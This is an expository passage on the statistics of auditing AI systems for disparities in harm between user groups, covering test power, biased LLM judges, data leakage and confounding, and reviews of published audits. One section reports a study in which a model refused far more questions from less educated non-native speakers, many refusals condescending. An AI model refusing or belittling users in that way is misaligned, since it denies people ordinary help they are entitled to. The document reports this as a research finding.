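Even a test designed for small samples can detect only large disparities when a group has just a handful of users. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a Bayesian test instead of a normal approximation for small groups, and maps the smallest disparity that counts as a violation at each group size. If a model gives 30% of the population an unfavourable decision, at least six people in a group of ten must receive one for the test to find a violation, and the threshold rises to nine if the population rate is 50%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the region below such limits a "no-power zone".

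Against a baseline harm rate of 5%, a group of ten users would need at least three harmful conversations for an exact one-sided test to find its rate significantly higher. The group's true harm rate would have to be about 38% to give an 80% chance of seeing that many. Power also depends on the choice of test. In *FairTree* (2026), which simulated samples of 500 people, one test kept high power when the minority was 20% of the sample, while another had low power whatever the minority's share.

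An auditor who knows in advance which small group might be at risk can detect a smaller gap by sampling that group more heavily. Suppose 2% of users write in a language that the developer has hardly tested. A random sample of 6,000 users would include about 120 of them, and the minimum detectable gap between them and everyone else would be 5.0 points. If the auditor instead draws 1,000 users from this group and 5,000 from the rest, the minimum detectable gap falls to 1.9 points.

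The group now makes up a sixth of the sample, so estimates for all users must weight it back to 2%. Each of its members gets a weight of 0.02/(1/6) = 0.12, and each other user 0.98/(5/6) ≈ 1.18. This weighting makes the overall harm rate less precise, as if the sample had about 5,200 users instead of 6,000. Drawing 3,000 from the group would lower the detectable gap further, to 1.4 points, but the overall rate would then be only as precise as one from 3,100 users. The same weights must be used to calculate the boundaries between fifths, the harm rates of the fifths and their standard errors, so that the "top fifth" is a fifth of all users rather than a fifth of the sample.

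### When the audit finds nothing

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that an audit can find no disparity for at least three reasons: none exists, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the groups were too small. The printed output looks the same in each case. They audited models on invented patient records for 16 diseases. The difference in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points, but it was not significant for any disease. The smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, and at that size the minimum detectable effect was 33 points. The audit therefore provided almost no evidence about whether the models treated age groups equally.

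Roy and colleagues recommend dividing each observed gap by its minimum detectable effect, and found that this ratio predicted significance better than the gap alone did. This is to be expected, since a p-value also depends on the gap divided by its standard error. An auditor learns more by comparing the minimum detectable effect with the smallest gap that would matter. If a gap of 2 points would justify action but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 3 points or more, a non-significant result would not rule out a gap large enough to act on.

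Scores that count only significant gaps can hide this problem. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes measuring each group's disparity by the distance from zero to its confidence interval, which is zero whenever the interval includes zero, and then averaging over all groups. The measure avoids false alarms, but it treats a group too small to test as having no disparity. If one of ten groups has an interval that starts 2 points above zero and the other nine score zero, the average is 0.2. Adding 90 groups too small to test would lower it to 0.02 without any change in the model.

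An upper confidence bound on the gap is more informative than a non-significant result alone. Suppose the top fifth of 2,000 test users has a harm rate 0.8 points above everyone else's, with a standard error of 1.22. The gap is not significant, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.8 + 1.645 × 1.22 = 2.8 points. If the auditor decided beforehand that gaps under 3 points are tolerable (the *equivalence margin*), they can conclude that this gap is tolerable. With a margin of 2 points, the same data would be inconclusive. By the earlier formula, if the true gap is zero, the upper bound will fall below 3.0 points 80% of the time, so 3.0 points is the smallest margin such an audit can expect to meet.

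For rare harms, such bounds are loose. If none of 400 users had a harmful conversation, the 95% upper bound on their harm rate is about 3/400, or 0.75%, which is more than seven times the average rate of 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 users with no harmful conversations. If these users had the average rate, there would be at least one harmful conversation among them 78% of the time.

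A more basic difficulty is that the bound applies to only one ranking. A learner that ranked users at random would have a true gap of zero and would easily meet the margin, even if second-language phone users suffered twice as much harm as everyone else. To rule out large gaps for particular groups, the auditor must name them and use simultaneous bounds. For groups nobody has named, the most honest option is again to report what the audit detects in simulation. In the table above, an audit with 4,000 discovery users finds a pair with a harm rate of 8% almost 90% of the time but could easily miss one at 6.5%.

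Ashouri and Henderson (2025), in *Evaluating and Testing for Actionable Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, set the margin in terms of predictive accuracy instead. For a randomized trial, they compare a model that lets the treatment effect vary between people with one that does not, and give a confidence interval for the gain in accuracy. A researcher can then check whether the gain exceeds a threshold of practical significance. This suits someone deciding whether to deploy the more complicated model. It could mislead a harm auditor, because the attributes may explain less than 1% of the variance in harm labels even when one group has twice the risk of the rest. An auditor using a threshold that seems modest in terms of accuracy could dismiss that difference.

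### Several learners and several harms

An auditor who tries four learners and reports the one with the smallest p-value has four chances of a false positive. A Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold for each learner to 0.0125, which raises the minimum detectable effect on 2,000 test users from 3.0 to 3.8 points. The auditor would need about 54% more users to bring it back to 3.0. Choosing the learner within the discovery sample, or combining several into one score as Fava does, avoids the need for this correction.

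When two learners are nearly tied, Chernozhukov and colleagues report the full range spanned by their two intervals. In the Indian immunization trial, the neural network's 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.69 to 1.11, and combining it with elastic net's interval gives a range of 0.69 to 1.26. The 95% guarantee still holds if a reader picks one of the two learners at random. If the reader picks after seeing the results, the guarantee drops to 90%, since each interval may miss its target 5% of the time and the reader might pick whichever one missed. Chernozhukov and colleagues kept the 95% level because they thought their readers unlikely to choose that way. A developer or campaigner reading an audit has a strong incentive to do so, so an auditor should start from 97.5% intervals to keep the guarantee at 95%.

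Measuring several harms, such as false statements, dangerous advice and insults, raises a different problem, because each needs its own test. Merging them into one label, "any of the three", avoids the need to correct for multiple tests, but the most common harm will dominate the label. If false statements occur in 4.9% of conversations and dangerous advice in 0.1%, a test of the merged label is in effect a test of false statements. Lowering the severity threshold involves a similar trade-off, because it gives the auditor more cases but of a milder harm. Instead, the auditor can name one measure as primary and correct for the others, or test each of the three at a third of the overall error rate.

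An auditor who splits the sample only once can start with a long list of harm measures, choose among them in the discovery sample, and correct for multiple testing only across those chosen, as Yin and Small do for health outcomes. With 250 splits, some would select dangerous advice and others insults, so the median p-value would combine results for different harms. An auditor who plans to repeat the splits should therefore fix the harm measure first.

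### The advance plan

Auditors have an advantage over researchers who reanalyse old trials. The harm labels don't exist until reviewers have read the conversations, so an auditor can publish a plan at a time when nobody could have fitted it to the results. For the 6,000 users, it might read as follows:

| What to fix | A possible choice |
|---|---|
| Harm measure | One yes/no label, decided by a majority of three reviewers who can't see the user's attributes |
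| Attributes | The 40 recorded before the conversation, with no later additions |
| Learner | Elastic net or a random forest, whichever predicts better within each discovery sample |
| Number of groups | Fifths of the harm score, with the top fifth compared to everyone else |
| Split fraction | Half for discovery and half for testing |
| Number of splits | 250, or more if the share of significant splits is close to one half |
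| Seeds | The numbers from a public lottery drawn after the plan is published |
| Smallest gap that matters | 3 points, also used as the equivalence margin |
| Verdict | Significant if twice the median p-value is at most 0.05 |

The best comparison group for the top fifth of users depends on how harm is distributed. If harm rises steadily from the lowest fifth to the top fifth, comparing those two is more powerful because the gap between them is larger. If harm is concentrated in one group, the lowest fifth is hardly safer than the middle, so it is better to compare the top fifth with the other 80% of users.

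The lottery prevents the auditor from trying several seeds in private before announcing one. The smallest gap that matters is the hardest entry to agree on, because it depends on how bad the harm is and what a remedy would cost. If it is set after the results are in, a developer could dismiss any gap as too small to matter, and a critic could call any upper bound too high.

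## Which faults in the data can a valid test not detect?

A published plan stops the auditor from choosing the group, the split or the verdict after seeing the results. Splitting the data also protects against the auditor's search, but against nothing else. If the records of all 6,000 users share a fault, the discovery and test samples both contain it, so the learner finds its effect in one and the auditor confirms that effect in the other. Adding users or splits doesn't correct the mistaken result and makes it look more certain.

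### Labels that err more for some users

Suppose every user runs the same 5% risk, and that a language model labels the conversations instead of human reviewers. This *automated judge* catches every harmful conversation, but it also flags 2% of the harmless ones from first-language writers and 6% of those from second-language writers. The recorded harm rates are then

5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.9% and 5% + 0.06 × 95% = 10.7%.

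The gap of 3.8 points comes entirely from the judge. A learner would find second-language writing in nearly every discovery sample of 4,000, and about nine in ten test samples of 2,000 would give a significant result. The median p-value would typically be about 0.001. A permutation test or a Bonferroni correction wouldn't help, because the labels do depend on the attributes. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the judge labels about 96% of conversations correctly.

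More generally, if a judge catches a share s of harmful conversations and flags a share f of harmless ones, it records a true harm rate of θ as sθ + f(1 − θ). If s and f are the same for everyone, the judge shrinks a real gap between groups by the factor s − f but can't create one. If they differ between groups, the judge can create a gap, or hide or reverse a real one. Suppose second-language phone users have a true harm rate of 8% and everyone else 4%. A judge with no false flags that catches 45% of the harm in the first group and 90% in the second would record 3.6% for both.

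Judges do differ this much between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, in which people checked a judge's verdicts on two models' answers in ten languages. The judge disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French, but at most 5% in four others. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Many of the prompts were deliberate attacks, so these rates may not apply to ordinary conversations. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found agreement typically above 85% across languages, but lower and more variable for Igbo.

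LLM judges also make errors in the other direction. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge that marked the Hindi translation of an answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

The cleanest evidence comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which put seven groups into 421 identical templates and asked four language models which sentences were hateful. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but two missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model missed the hate against women in 30 templates. In 22 of those, it explained the statement as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but recognized an attack on a protected group when the target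 changed. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex didn't close the gap.

These groups are the people spoken about, not users. But an auditor can apply the same design to users by rewriting some second-language writers' messages in standard English, keeping the content and the answer the same, and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

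*Prediction-powered inference* combines many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. Reviewers relabel a random subsample, and the auditor uses it to estimate the judge's average error:

corrected rate = judge's rate among all users + average of (reviewer's label − judge's label) in the subsample.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s and shows how it can fail when the aim is to compare groups. In the example, the average correction is −1.9 points for first-language writers and −5.7 for second-language writers, which brings both groups back to 5%. If the auditor pools the two groups and subtracts the overall average of 3.8 points from each, the corrected rates are 3.1% and 6.9%, and the false gap is as large as before. No number of extra human labels will remove this gap, so the auditor must correct each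 group separately.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of the same mistake in a comparison of two models on biology questions. The first model was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Separate prediction-powered corrections for each model got the direction right but overstated the lead at 14.9 points, and their interval excluded the true value. The judge was barely better than chance on one model's answers, and no correction worked well there.

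Judge labels need correction even when they agree closely with reviewers. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests on raw judge labels. In one setting with yes/no labels, the tests gave about 37% false positives even though Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). Corrected tests stayed near the nominal 5%.

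Arawjo advises drawing the subsample at random within each group, with at least 30 human labels per group, and tuning the judge only on other data. At a harm rate of 5%, 30 labels are far too few, because they would include only one or two harmful conversations. Suppose reviewers relabel 300 conversations from each group instead. The judge mislabels 5.7% of second-language writers' conversations, which is more than the share that are harmful, so the plain formula would be slightly less precise for them than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. By a formula that Arawjo recommends, the 300 labels per group then give the same precision as about 500 human labels for second-language writers and 830 for everyone else. The audit could detect a gap of about 3.1 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 4.4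 using the 600 human labels alone and 1.4 if reviewers read all 6,000 conversations.

These corrections are for groups named in advance. To use them with a learner, the auditor can correct each conversation's label. If reviewers read each conversation with probability π, the corrected label is the judge's label plus, for conversations they read, (reviewer's label − judge's label)/π. Individual values can fall far outside the range 0 to 1. With π = 0.1, for example, a false flag that a reviewer catches becomes −9. But the corrected labels are right on average for every set of attributes, so they provide the unbiased signal that Chernozhukov and colleagues' framework requires. The auditor can use them to estimate the calibration slope and the sorted-group harm rates in every split.

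The corrected labels are noisier than reviewers' labels, with about eight times the variance in the example. When harm is rare, it is better for reviewers to read every flagged conversation and a random tenth of the rest. If the judge also misses a fifth of all harm, this sampling plan would have reviewers read about 1,000 conversations instead of 6,000, and the variance would be about three times that of reviewers' labels.

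### Harms that reviewers don't recognize

All these corrections move the judge's labels towards the reviewers', so they help only if the reviewers are right. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, studied harms to disabled people with annotators who had disabilities. They gave three models 175 prompts, many of them everyday questions, and collected 525 answers. In one example, a model tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. In another, someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for everything that could go wrong outside, and the model gives a full list.

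Two automated classifiers flagged only 1% and 2% of the answers that the annotators called harmful. One was a general moderation tool and the other a hate-speech detector, so neither was built to catch bad advice. A judge with detailed instructions might do better. But even the two annotators who labelled each answer, who had relevant experience, disagreed on 27.2% of the answers, most often about whether an answer denied a user's rights or encouraged a user to hide a disability.

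This creates two problems for the audit plan in the last section. First, the plan hides users' attributes from reviewers, which prevents prejudice but also hides why an answer is dangerous. Advice to touch the pan may look merely careless to a reviewer who doesn't know that the user is blind. Second, a harm is recorded only if a majority of reviewers recognize it. If each of three reviewers independently has a one-in-three chance of recognizing a subtle harm, it will be recorded only 26% of the time, while a harm that each has a 90% chance of recognizing will be recorded 97% of the time. Harm that mostly affects a minority could therefore be missing from the labels before any test is run.

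An auditor can have a second panel, with experience of the disability or language in question, label a random subsample of the conversations with the relevant attribute visible. The auditor should report the two panels' labels separately, because knowing the user's attribute may change how the second panel judges a conversation.

### Attributes that are missing or inferred

Auditors often don't know users' attributes, such as race. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) could determine race for only 920 of the 7,166 patients whose insurance requests they examined. If an auditor drops users whose attributes are missing, the results describe only the people whose attributes were on record.

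The auditor may instead have a program guess the attribute from the user's writing. Suppose half of users are second-language writers, their harm rate is 6% against 4% for everyone else, and the program is wrong about 20% of each group. The users it labels second-language writers then have a harm rate of 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 4% = 5.6%, and the others 4.4%. The gap falls from 2 points to 1.2, and the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many users to detect it. The gap shrinks more for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of users and the program is wrong about 10% of members and 10% of non-members, only 32% of those it places in the group belong there, and the gap shrinks by more than two thirds. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025) reports simulations in which a causal forest steadily lost power as errors in an attribute became more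 common.

Random errors like these can only hide a gap, but errors related to harm can create one. Suppose all users run the same risk, but the program reads whole conversations, and people who receive a bad answer write short, confused replies that look like second-language writing. If it labels 60% of the 300 harmed users as second-language writers but 50% of the other 5,700, the recorded harm rates are 5.9% for users labeled as second-language writers and 4.0% for the rest. This gap too would replicate in fresh data. The auditor can prevent it by using only text from before the first answer, or from earlier conversations. The auditor could also ask a few hundred randomly chosen users directly to learn how often the program is wrong, then scale up a gap that random errors had shrunk, though this wouldn't restore the lost statistical power.

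Replacing inferred identity with self-reports can change what an audit measures. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models refused more requests when users stated that they were Black, but refused hardly any when users wrote in a dialect associated with Black speakers. Audits based on stated and inferred identity could therefore find opposite gaps, and both could be correct. The report should name the group by what the auditor measured, such as "users whose messages a program classed as dialect".

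### Several conversations from one user

The running example has one conversation per user. Suppose the auditor instead collects ten conversations from each of 600 users, again 6,000 in total. Sixty of these users have a harm rate of 32% because of what they usually ask, and the other 540 have a rate of 2%. None of the 40 attributes is related to this difference.

If the auditor randomly splits the conversations in half between the discovery and test samples, nearly every user appears in both. Forty yes/no attributes are enough to identify each user, so a flexible learner can memorize which users had a harmful conversation in the discovery sample. About 103 of the 600 users would have at least one among their five conversations in that sample, and half of those 103 would be high-risk users. In the test sample, the 103 would have a harm rate of about 17%, against 2.5% for everyone else. The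 learner would seem to have found a large difference in harm based on attributes that are unrelated to harm, and its scores would be useless for anyone outside the 600.

Splitting by user prevents this leak because the learner then has no training data from the test users. The auditor should also keep all accounts that belong to one person in the same part of the split. The standard errors still need to account for repeated conversations from the same user, since ten conversations from one user carry less information than ten from different users. In this example, a test that treats conversations as independent would give a false positive about 15% of the time instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to average each user's labels and analyze the 600 averages. A permutation test should likewise keep each user's labels together when shuffling.

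The auditor also has to decide whether to count users or conversations. Sampling one conversation per user gives an occasional user the same weight as someone who talks to the assistant all day, although the heavier user is exposed to far more harm.

### People and versions that the logs leave out

Harm can also cause users to disappear from the data. Suppose 5% of both language groups are harmed, and every unharmed user stays in the logs. Of the harmed users, 90% of first-language writers stay, but half of the harmed second-language writers close their accounts and delete their data. The recorded harm rates are then 4.5% and 2.6%, so second-language writers look safer even though both groups were harmed at the same rate.

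If leaving depends only on recorded attributes, the auditor can weight the remaining users to match the full population. Weighting fails when leaving depends on the harm itself. According to Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, comparisons between groups may then be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how people came to be in the data. Without such assumptions, if 10% of a group is missing, its true harm rate could lie anywhere in a range of 10 percentage points, which is far wider than the gaps the audit is trying to detect.

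It is better to draw the sample when users sign up and follow everyone in it, including those who leave. Users who opt out of data collection have to be reached another way, such as by survey. Complaints are a poor substitute for either, because people differ in how readily they complain, and Kim and colleagues note that later reports can't capture harm done in the moment. Some of those affected never use the system. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctor uses a language model to write clinical notes. A log of the doctor's attributes does not show which patients the errors affect.

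The model may change during data collection. Suppose the developer fixes the problem halfway through, so that second-language phone users' harm rate falls from 8% to 4%, the same as everyone else's. A random split puts both versions in both samples, and the auditor will confirm an average gap of 2 points that no longer exists. A staged release can also create a gap between users. If phone users receive a more harmful version a month before everyone else, phone use will predict harm even though both groups would have the same harm rate on the same version.

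The auditor should therefore record which model version produced each answer, compare users within versions and repeat the test on the version now in use. The auditor may also need new human labels. Fiedler notes that prediction-powered corrections generally need them for each new model, because a judge's errors depend on the answers it evaluates. Mozer adds that providers often update language models without notice, so the version of the judge that evaluated the conversations reviewers checked may differ from the version that evaluated the rest.

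### A real gap with another explanation

Even with perfect records, a gap need not mean that the assistant treats two users differently. Suppose it gives harmful answers in 12% of conversations about medicines and 2% of all others, whoever is asking. Medicines are the subject of 60% of second-language phone users' conversations and 20% of everyone else's. The harm rates are then

0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2% = 8% and 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%.

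Pfohl and colleagues show that this problem is general, because when groups differ in their circumstances or in how common an outcome is, even the best possible prediction model will usually perform better for some groups than for others. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable measure of fairness. They propose a *controlled evaluation*, which reweights the whole population to match one group on some variable and then compares the two. Here, the auditor would weight all conversations so that 60% concern medicines. The population's harm rate would then be 8%, the same as the group's, and the adjusted gap would be zero.

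Adjusting for the task changes what the gap measures. The unadjusted gap shows which users the harm falls on. A second-language phone user who is given a dangerous dose is still in danger even if everyone else asking about medicines gets equally bad answers. The adjusted gap shows whether these users get worse answers than others to the same kind of question. A developer needs both to know what to fix. In the example, the remedy is better answers about medicines, and second-language phone users would benefit most.

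The developer may still be at fault when the adjusted gap is zero. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't always distinguish a difficult task from a model that does the task badly. For example, the assistant may answer questions about medicines poorly because nobody tested it on them.

Adjustment also needs enough users from both groups doing the same tasks. Selvaraj and colleagues work for the company whose system they audited. They had set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for differences in error rates. For race, the unadjusted interval ran from −4.8 to 3.7 points, just within tolerance. After adjustment for the medical guideline and the patient's sex, it ran from −4.7 to 5.5 points, and they called the evidence inconclusive.

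Adjusting for the wrong variables can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the assistant misunderstands second-language writers, who then need more messages to explain themselves, and the extra messages make a harmful answer more likely. Comparing only conversations of equal length would hide part of the harm that the misunderstanding caused. The auditor should adjust for what users wanted when they arrived, but not for anything that the assistant's answers could have changed.

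## What have audits of real systems found, and which findings were tested on fresh data?

Most published audits of AI models compare groups that the auditors chose beforehand. A few auditors have searched for groups instead, and fewer still have tested their findings on data not used in the search. Most of these tests come from hospitals, because hospital records show what happened to each patient and therefore whether a prediction was right.

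### A search through chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model on 178,684 chest X-rays to recognize enlarged hearts. They fitted a simplified version of the slice-discovery algorithm Domino to another 22,263 images, then used it to sort 22,281 test images into 15 groups. After a Bonferroni correction, the model's accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from its accuracy on all other test images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups Domino found, but only from 80% to about 95% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray.

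Chance can't explain gaps this large, but the largest is less of a discovery than it seems. Domino had access to the model's predictions, and the group with 61% accuracy consists almost entirely of images in which the model had predicted an enlarged heart. Measuring accuracy in this group is therefore much like checking how often the model's positive predictions are right, which takes no search. The group also isn't a kind of patient, because membership depends on the model's prediction.

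In another group, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The group contained more men and heavier patients than the rest of the data, so Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics to a specialist. Their figures for recorded attributes don't support that. The model detected 48% of enlarged hearts among all men and 47% among patients with a body-mass index above 40. They didn't report the figure for heavy men. A second search found a group with many older patients in which the model detected 17% of enlarged hearts, but it detected 45% among all patients over 60. Both descriptions are true of their groups on average, but they also fit many patients for whom the model works as well as usual.

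The second search differed from the first only in measuring the similarity of X-rays with a medical image model instead of a general one. It found gaps of about the same size, but the groups' descriptions differed. Four of its 15 groups had a link to lung disease, compared with none in the first search. Both searches found a group with many pacemakers and low accuracy. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

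### Two scores in hospital use

Modenesi and colleagues applied their method, which groups patients by what predicts the outcome, to two scores that American hospitals and health systems have used. One score selected patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it predicted patients' costs instead of their health, and so understated the needs of Black patients, who incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients. Modenesi and colleagues used artificial records covering 48,784 patient-years, which Obermeyer's team had generated from the real ones. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and fixed their protocol before looking at any group.

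The score was almost exactly right on average, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But in the audit sample it was wrong for all five groups the forest had found in the discovery sample. It predicted 0.78 conditions too few for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the data, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for the other four groups.

The audit also separated two reasons why the score understated Black patients' illness. Black patients were more likely to be in the group whose illness the score understated regardless of race (49% of Black patient-years, against 33% of White). Within that group, the score understated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. A model trained to predict illness instead of cost had no detectable error in any of the groups. This audit has the strongest design of those discussed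 here, but it used data on synthetic patients.

The other score, APACHE IVa, predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. This audit used real records, and data from the 44 hospitals in the audit sample were not used to form the groups. The score predicted 11.0% mortality, but 8.1% of patients died. Much of the excess was in a low-risk group with half of all stays, where the score predicted 5.4% mortality and 2.4% died. In a group where most patients were on ventilators, it predicted 21.2% and 16.9% died. The audit detected no error in a moderate-risk group.

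Modenesi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they decided to analyze the score's overall errors only after they had used the same audit sample to compare demographic groups. Their simulations showed that, with few hospitals of unequal size, the test gave false positives about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. At a stricter cut-off, the error in the low-risk group is still significant, but the error among ventilated patients is not.

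### Named groups and thin data

Auditors who name their groups in advance don't have to search for them, but they often have too little data to test every group on the list. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) asked in which groups of intensive-care patients a random forest and a logistic regression, both trained to predict death in hospital, disagree. The study compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. It covered 158 groups named in advance and used 50,650 test admissions.

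In nine of the 158 groups, the difference was significantly larger than 0.05, the smallest difference Adu Bonsu had decided to count. If every true difference were exactly 0.05, about four groups would pass that test by chance. But eight of the nine consist of all heart patients or a subset of them, such as those over 80, so these eight probably reflect one real pattern. Only the group of all heart patients, with 3,386 admissions, was large enough for adequate power. No group met the full criteria for high priority, which also included the death rate.

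Adu Bonsu also checked whether the same groups stood out in different data. Groups' ranks by AUC difference in the validation data had a correlation of only 0.03 with their ranks by priority in the test data. The priority index includes the death rate, so the two rankings wouldn't match perfectly even with unlimited data. Still, an auditor who used the validation data to choose which groups to worry about would have done little better than chance.

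The KAISEN audit by Roy and colleagues also named its groups in advance, but its patients were invented. For 12 of the 15 attributes tested, the average gap in error rates was smaller than the minimum detectable effect, but for ten of those 12, the gaps were significant in at least 11 of the 16 diseases. The formula for the minimum detectable effect uses only the smallest group for each attribute, and it therefore seems to set the minimum too high here. The audit did not test the largest gap, which was 70 percentage points between combinations of race and insurance. The smallest combination had about three patients with the disease.

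The part of KAISEN that diagnoses why a gap exists produced a more worrying result. It was right in all 144 cases where Roy and colleagues correctly specified which columns of the data carried the bias. When they specified the wrong columns, it missed the bias in all 48 cases and gave no warning.

### Do less fluent writers get worse answers?

Audits of language models have mostly tested named groups, and several directly concern the second-language writers in the running example. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short biographies of imaginary users before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. On the 817 questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all answered less accurately for users with little education and for non-native speakers than without a biography. Claude refused to answer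 almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The authors counted 44% of its refusals to less educated users as condescending or mocking.

All three models are now old, and the authors acknowledge that their generated biographies may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) used real people instead. They collected more than 12,000 annotations from 124 people whose native language they knew, and found that the quality of models' answers differed between native and non-native speakers. Answers to non-native speakers got even worse when the model recognized or was told that the writer was not a native speaker, which suggests that the writing itself is only part of the cause.

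The largest and most recent study is *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026). Zhou and colleagues took requests that real users had written in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into English several times, with instructions to write well or badly in five respects, such as vocabulary, organization and spelling. They then collected answers from 34 open-weight models to the same 5,000 translations. For each extra point a translation scored on a four-point fluency scale, answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, depending on which aspect of the writing was rated. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models rarely copied a user's spelling mistakes but tended to match poor organization and vocabulary.

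One of the five aspects was content. To write badly in this aspect, the translator had to leave ideas vague and undeveloped, so some of the worst requests probably lacked information that the models needed. The judge, another language model, saw a complete translation and could mark an answer down for missing something that wasn't in the request. Real second-language writers may also leave things out, but a developer can't fix that by making the model handle bad grammar better. Among pairs of requests with similar meaning, better grammar went with slightly worse answers. This is hard to explain and is a reason not to rely on the results for any single aspect.

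Results for other groups are less consistent. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports slightly lower accuracy on one benchmark for questions in African American English. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), which tested predictions of drug side effects, ChatGPT-4o did worse for highly educated users, the opposite of what Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

Three studies, using different models and different ways of varying the user, have therefore found worse answers for non-native speakers. Their agreement is a kind of test on fresh data, and a better one than splitting a single sample, because the studies don't share the same faults. The evidence of worse answers for less educated users is weaker. None of these studies sampled ordinary conversations with a deployed assistant along with the users' actual attributes, so they can't show how much harm either group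 experiences in practice.

### Changing only the user's name

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, drew on 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT subscribers. The researchers generated new answers to real prompts, varying only the user's name in the model's records, and had a language model compare the answers. They found no significant difference in quality, such as accuracy or clarity, between names typical of men and women or between names typical of four racial groups.

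They also counted pairs of answers that reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. A chatbot can give the same person different answers, so some pairs match a stereotype by chance. To correct for this, they subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype, such as advising John to become a nurse and Mary a doctor. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% across random prompts, but above 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Human raters agreed closely with the language model about gender, but less about race.

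These results don't contradict the studies of non-native speakers. Changing the name while keeping the message the same isolates the effect of the name, but it can't detect harm that depends on how people write or what they ask. ChatGPT also had access to a name in only about 15% of conversations at the time.

The same paper also uses a language model to search for differences between the answers given to two groups. The model reads samples of answers, proposes features that differ, such as simpler language, and then checks every answer for each feature. In the algorithm as described, the answers that suggest a feature are also among those used to test it. This overlap probably matters little when a few samples out of thousands suggest each feature. The search looks only for differences between answers, so the auditor still has to name the groups of users.

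Sharma and colleagues published rates of worrying conversations for Claude, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT. Both sets of rates are averages over all conversations or users, with no breakdown by kind of user.

### Whose opinions do models get wrong?

Researchers sometimes ask language models to answer surveys in place of people, and an audit can measure how much the models' errors depend on people's recorded attributes. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans and asked the models how each person had answered two questions about vaccines. They then regressed the size of each error on those six attributes.

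On the question of whether vaccines are safe, the six variables explained 28% of the variation in errors for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13% for Gemini 3 Flash and 7% for GPT-5.4-mini. Party mattered most. On a five-point scale, Claude was off by an average of 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. On the other question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the variables explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in each model's errors.

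Huang and Lee calculated these shares on the same 340 people to whom they fitted the regression, which makes them somewhat too high. With eight coefficients, a regression on pure noise would explain about 2.4% on average. That would account for much of the 4% but little of the 28%, and Claude's party coefficient is eight times its standard error. GPT-5.4-mini's answers about the same person varied more from run to run, which lowers the share that any variable can explain, so its 7% doesn't show that it treats groups more alike. The survey respondents were not users of these models, so the harm here is that a study could misrepresent Republicans, not that Republicans get worse answers.

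### Randomized trials

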